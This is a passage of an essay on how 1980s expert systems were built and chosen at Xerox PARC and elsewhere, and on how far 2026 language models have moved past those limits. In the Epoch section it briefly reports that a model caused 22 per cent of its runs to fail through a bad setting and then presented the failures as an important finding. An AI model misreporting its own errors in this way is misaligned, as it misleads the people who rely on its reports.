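- If the organism is rod-shaped, it is not Bacteroides.

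Given a gram-negative rod, the program concludes that it is E. coli. Suppose an expert adds a rule that a gram-negative rod is Pseudomonas. The program will then conclude both that the organism is E. coli, from the old rules, and that it is Pseudomonas and therefore not E. coli. As with R1, an engineer who read the new rule on its own would see nothing wrong.

The advice to consult several experts went against normal practice. Smith explained that developers usually worked with one because capturing even one person's perspective was hard enough. Mittal and Dym argued in *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts* (1985) that relying on one person made it difficult to judge whether a task was suitable and to acquire the detailed knowledge it required. They called their article anecdotal, and Mittal also co-wrote the PARC assessment. Smith's agreement is stronger evidence because he worked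 for another company and reached the same view after his own project had relied on a single expert.

Bobrow and colleagues divided the work into six stages: identifying the problem, conceptualising the knowledge, prototyping, creating user interfaces, testing and redefining the system, and maintaining the knowledge base. They told developers to expect to discard nearly all of the prototype's code. Smith found that companies were very reluctant to do this, because even a prototype with known faults could be useful. He proposed a series of releases instead, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to manage them.

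### Empty tools and shared knowledge

By 1986 many companies were selling software for building expert systems. Bobrow and colleagues warned that these tools were not expert systems themselves, and that a buyer still had to find experts, interview them and organise what they said. Some vendors claimed that rules, or logic, could express everything. Bobrow and colleagues answered that one could say the same of English. The practical question was whether people could state their knowledge concisely and change it easily. Most complete problems needed more than one notation.

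Senator gives a similar reason for the vendors' failure. Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and Intellicorp sold consulting and general-purpose tools, but customers wanted products that already contained knowledge of their own industry, because acquiring that knowledge was the main cost.

None of the four companies exists today, but some of them declined slowly. Gaines (2000) reported in *Knowledge Science and Technology* that Teknowledge still had about 50 employees and annual revenue of $12 million in 2000. Intellicorp did not sell its assets until 2019. Gaines also looked up the companies on a list of more than 60 tools and found that most had disappeared and the survivors had generally moved into e-commerce.

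Gensym was an exception, with revenue of $36 million from products that included G2, a general tool. The drug company Eli Lilly used G2 to monitor its fermentation tanks. Within weeks, the specialist who had been doing this work was satisfied that the system reached the same conclusions he did, and it freed 40 hours of his time each month. Colleagues called it "Phil in a box" after the specialist, who took early retirement in 1993. A general tool could succeed when a customer had a valuable problem and a willing expert.

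Bobrow and colleagues hoped for what they called a shell, something between an empty tool and a finished system. A shell for planning would come with concepts of time, tasks and resources, and with general facts, such as that a person can be in only one place at a time. Different projects could then share this knowledge. In the longer term, they hoped users would create and maintain community knowledge bases without knowledge engineers. They considered this "well beyond the current state of the art".

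Five years later, Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) reported in *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* that developers were still building a new knowledge base from scratch for almost every system. Senator was one of the group, so his later view of the costs is not entirely independent of theirs. They identified several obstacles to sharing, including incompatible languages and, even when the languages matched, different ways of categorizing objects. One knowledge base might sort objects into physical and abstract ones, while another sorted them by whether they could be taken apart. A program could not combine the two until somebody had worked out how the categories corresponded.

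Some of the hope survived in business software. Developers turned expert-system technology into "business rules", a separate layer of a company's software where managers could specify procedures in familiar terms with little help from programmers. Gaines saw this as a sign that the technology had succeeded and become ordinary. But business rules mostly covered one company's procedures and policies, a much narrower aim than pooling the expertise of a whole field.

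People did begin to share expertise widely, but through the web. Gaines argued in 2000 that email and websites connected people to one another, forming a more powerful "expert system" than any AI program he could then conceive of. Stefik, who had predicted a network for producing and distributing knowledge, likewise came to see intelligence as arising from people and systems interacting online. The web distributed knowledge widely, as he and his colleagues had wanted, without solving the problem of incompatible knowledge bases, because people wrote for human readers, who could cope with differences in terminology.

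### Learning from what people have written

Programs later learned from that writing too. Senator describes large language models, which learn from huge quantities of internet text, as another way of capturing knowledge, after hand-coding and learning from data. Schlumberger had rejected machine learning in 1978 partly for lack of data. By the 2020s, developers had plenty of text on any subject that people discussed at length.

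The change shows in the paper titles at the conference on Innovative Applications of AI, which began in 1989 as a venue for systems in actual use. Six of the 30 papers that year had "expert" in their titles. In 2025, four of the nine papers on deployed applications mentioned large language models in their titles. Titles are only a rough guide, since a team that uses a language model may still ask experts what the system should do or have them check its answers.

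Learning from text saves the most interviewing where experts have already written down what they know. Bobrow and colleagues were mainly concerned with knowledge that experts had not written down. Much of what Xerox's designers knew became text only because the Pride team questioned them and then tried to work from their answers. A company with such unwritten knowledge would still need to get it from its staff, but it could then give the written answers to a language model and skip most of the rule coding.

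A language model's knowledge is harder to check in one respect. Other geologists could read Gilreath's rules and say where they disagreed. Senator points out that internet text is uncurated and may be inaccurate, and that a model stores what it learns as a vast set of numerical weights, which people can barely examine, if at all. Geologists would have to judge the model's knowledge mainly by testing its answers on wells they already understood.

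## The abandoned Darn project: which problems were suitable

Acquiring an expert's knowledge took so long that a badly chosen problem could waste years of work. Xerox lost only a few months on Darn, a prototype to help technicians diagnose and repair a computer's disk subsystem. Mittal and Bobrow knew the project firsthand, having written a laboratory report on it with Johan de Kleer in 1985.

The disk looked like an excellent choice. It could fail in many ways, including electronic faults on several controller boards, and technicians had to run many tests to find the cause. According to their records, the disk took up 30 to 50 per cent of the repair group's resources.

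The team spent three months on the prototype, then stopped for another three for reasons outside the project. By the time work resumed, Xerox had phased out the disk because it caused so much trouble. The new disk had a single circuit board, so a technician who suspected a fault swapped the board and, if that did not help, sent the disk back to the manufacturer. An expert system could no longer save much time, and Darn's knowledge base still described the old disk.

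Bobrow and colleagues used the story to show that a problem may be solvable without AI. It also shows the risk of judging a project by how much trouble the problem causes. The cost of the faults made Darn look valuable, but it also gave Xerox a good reason to remove the faulty disk. R1 faced less of this risk because DEC's configuration problem came from giving customers a wide choice, which DEC wanted to keep offering.

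### Device controllers and test cases

Someone also asked the PARC researchers to consider an expert system for designing device controllers, the hardware through which a computer operates equipment such as disks. They explored the subject briefly, found that every controller had unique requirements, and turned the project down. Knowledge from one controller would have been little help in designing the next. Pride was also a design system, but one general plan covered many paper transports.

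Bobrow and colleagues had a theory of expertise that explains why repetition mattered. People start with basic knowledge and, by solving problems, build up specialised knowledge suited to those problems. Experts rely on this specialised knowledge in common cases and tend to go back to fundamentals only in difficult or unusual ones. A system on the article's "middle road", with explicit rules for a single task, could copy the specialised knowledge, but there was little of it to copy if every case was unusual.

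Asking prospective users for test cases was an easy way to check whether a problem was suitable. The team needed five to ten cases at the start. If a problem came up only once every six months, users would have few examples, probably with little in common. Good cases also let the engineers watch experts at work instead of relying on the experts' descriptions of what they did.

The experts had to be people who routinely solved the problem in their jobs, had a strong interest in a solution, and could spend much of their time on the project. Neither a theory of how to handle such cases nor an "eager and bright" beginner was enough.

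Wanting a system badly did not make a problem suitable either. Bobrow and colleagues gave the example of a manager who asks for an expert system that can make money on the stock market. They suggested judging a problem's value by whether management would commit the necessary people and money.

### The hour-or-two rule

A suitable task would probably take an expert an hour or two, not counting mechanical work such as making sketches or filling in forms. If it took only a few minutes, simpler technology could probably handle it, or it might not be worth automating. If it took more than a few hours, it was probably too difficult, and the knowledge it required had no clear limit.

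The exception was a long task that repeated a much shorter one several times in the same session. Checking 20 similar orders over a day, for instance, requires little more knowledge than checking one.

This was a rule of thumb, and Bobrow and colleagues gave no measurements to support it. They were using time as a rough guide to how much an expert had to know. It is a poor guide for some tasks, since a person can understand a joke in seconds and no expert system of 1986 could do so reliably. They therefore also listed abilities that a project should avoid depending on:

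- common sense, unless the builders could isolate very specific forms of it
- understanding English
- complicated geometric or spatial models
- complex causal or temporal relations
- understanding human intentions

The researchers called common sense a "tar pit". For example, they wanted planning programs to share the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time, but that person can still join a meeting elsewhere by telephone or send a deputy. To handle those exceptions, a program needs facts about telephones and deputies, which have exceptions of their own. An engineer could question a specialist about rollers and eventually cover the subject, but everyday knowledge has no such boundary, and people rarely notice that they are using it.

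Understanding English depends on the same knowledge. In "the technician took the board out of the cabinet because it was faulty", a reader knows that "it" probably means the board, though grammar also allows it to mean the cabinet. Reasoning about intentions, causes and events over time raised similar problems, because a small change in the situation could change which facts mattered. Senator lists the results among the main reasons people came to see expert systems as a failure: the systems lacked common sense, could not learn as the world changed, and gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge.

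### Why these were not permanent limits

Many people thought mathematics had already shown that computers could never match human intelligence. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

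Bobrow and colleagues replied that we can conclude very little from these theorems about how computers compare with people, because nobody really knows people's limits on the same kinds of problem. To show that machines are inferior, someone would also have to show that a person can do what Turing proved no program can. They likened the mistake to thinking that the theory of relativity means everything is relative.

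Their reply rebuts a supposed proof that machines must fall short, but it does not show that machines can match people. Their description of the listed abilities as beyond "the current state of the art" left open the possibility that a better method would provide them.

### Did selectiveness put sponsors off?

Senator suspects that such choosiness discouraged later sponsors, although he grants that it may have been profitable for a while. The two rejected or abandoned projects offer a way to test his suspicion.

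The device-controller project gives him some support. The researchers took a brief look at a problem someone brought them and declined it, and the article does not mention them offering an alternative. A sponsor who received that answer might well have stopped bringing them problems.

Darn is a better argument for being selective. The researchers accepted a problem that mattered, but a simpler disk solved it better than their program could have. If they had spent years completing Darn, Xerox would have paid for a system it could not use, which would not have encouraged it to sponsor another. Darn supports Senator's advice that business problems should drive the choice of technology.

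He also objected that expert systems often dealt with only a small part of a professional's work, so even a successful one had little effect on overall productivity. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of a doctor's job. The criteria don't account for this, since a task can be routine, take two hours and have plenty of test cases, yet fill little of the working week. The Darn team could at least check this, because the technicians' records showed how much of the group's work the disk accounted for.

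### The limits in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as about 12 hours on software tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is well above an hour or two.

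That was in March 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had to add tasks that take people far longer than its original ones.

Success half the time is a low standard for a working system, though. XCON configured more than 97 per cent of its VAX-11 orders. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, asked how long a task could be if models had to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. OpenAI's data on its own research work implied only about 12 minutes, and Google's data about 9, so the benchmark figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

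*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents could complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), a gap too large for task length alone to explain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had said in September that its system could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

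Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test how well the time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. The 1986 intuition that longer tasks are harder therefore still holds for long tasks, but the ceiling of a few hours does not.

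*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 each. For one, it had to adapt a published calculation about a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole, from five dimensions to four, which had taken one of the physicists about a day. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, an error much like that of an expert system applying a rule outside its range.

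Another problem required simulating fluid flow over a flat plate in three dimensions, so Astra had to build a complicated model of space and time. All 50 problems were written in terse, specialised English. The old warnings about English and complex spatial, causal and temporal reasoning no longer hold for well-specified problems like these.

Common sense and human intentions are harder to judge, because models now handle much of both in ordinary conversation but still make odd mistakes at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures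 as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

Newer models still do not meet the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others, and all six fell short. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thought its remaining weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors. The 1986 warning against relying on these abilities at all is out of date, but a model can still misjudge what its users want.

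These advances came from training language models, not from writing better rules. The models learn from text, so nobody has to list the facts about telephones and deputies. Developers then improve the models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Bobrow and colleagues were largely right about what builders could achieve with hand-written knowledge, and training has overcome most of the limits they described.

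### Value, alternatives and test cases now

The lower end of the hour-or-two rule is also out of date. Companies had to build each expert system separately, so automating a task that took a few minutes was rarely worth the effort. They can now use the same language model for thousands of different tasks, which makes many short ones worth automating.

A task's value still matters, because someone has to pay each time the model runs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observed that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Udinmwen reported that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That spending may be worthwhile for a leading AI laboratory, but few other employers could justify it.

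Business results have lagged behind what the models can do. Senator cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, although 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function. That finding dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues offer a more recent explanation for the lag, which is that work meeting 65 per cent of the criteria can be useful, but a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, and this uses up some of the time saved. The benefit comes quickly where a model reaches the full standard. For example, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step.

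The advice to look for other solutions still applies. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation that several employees may handle over several days. The core technology there is a database, and any AI has to work closely with it. A more capable model would not have changed the outcome of Darn, because swapping one circuit board would still have been easier than diagnosing several.

Test cases have become more important because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

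A company also needs its own cases, as Epoch did, to test whether a model is good enough for its work. It should check the accepted answers too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's physics solutions wrong, then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems. Each time, the expert's solution contained a subtle error and Astra's answer was correct.
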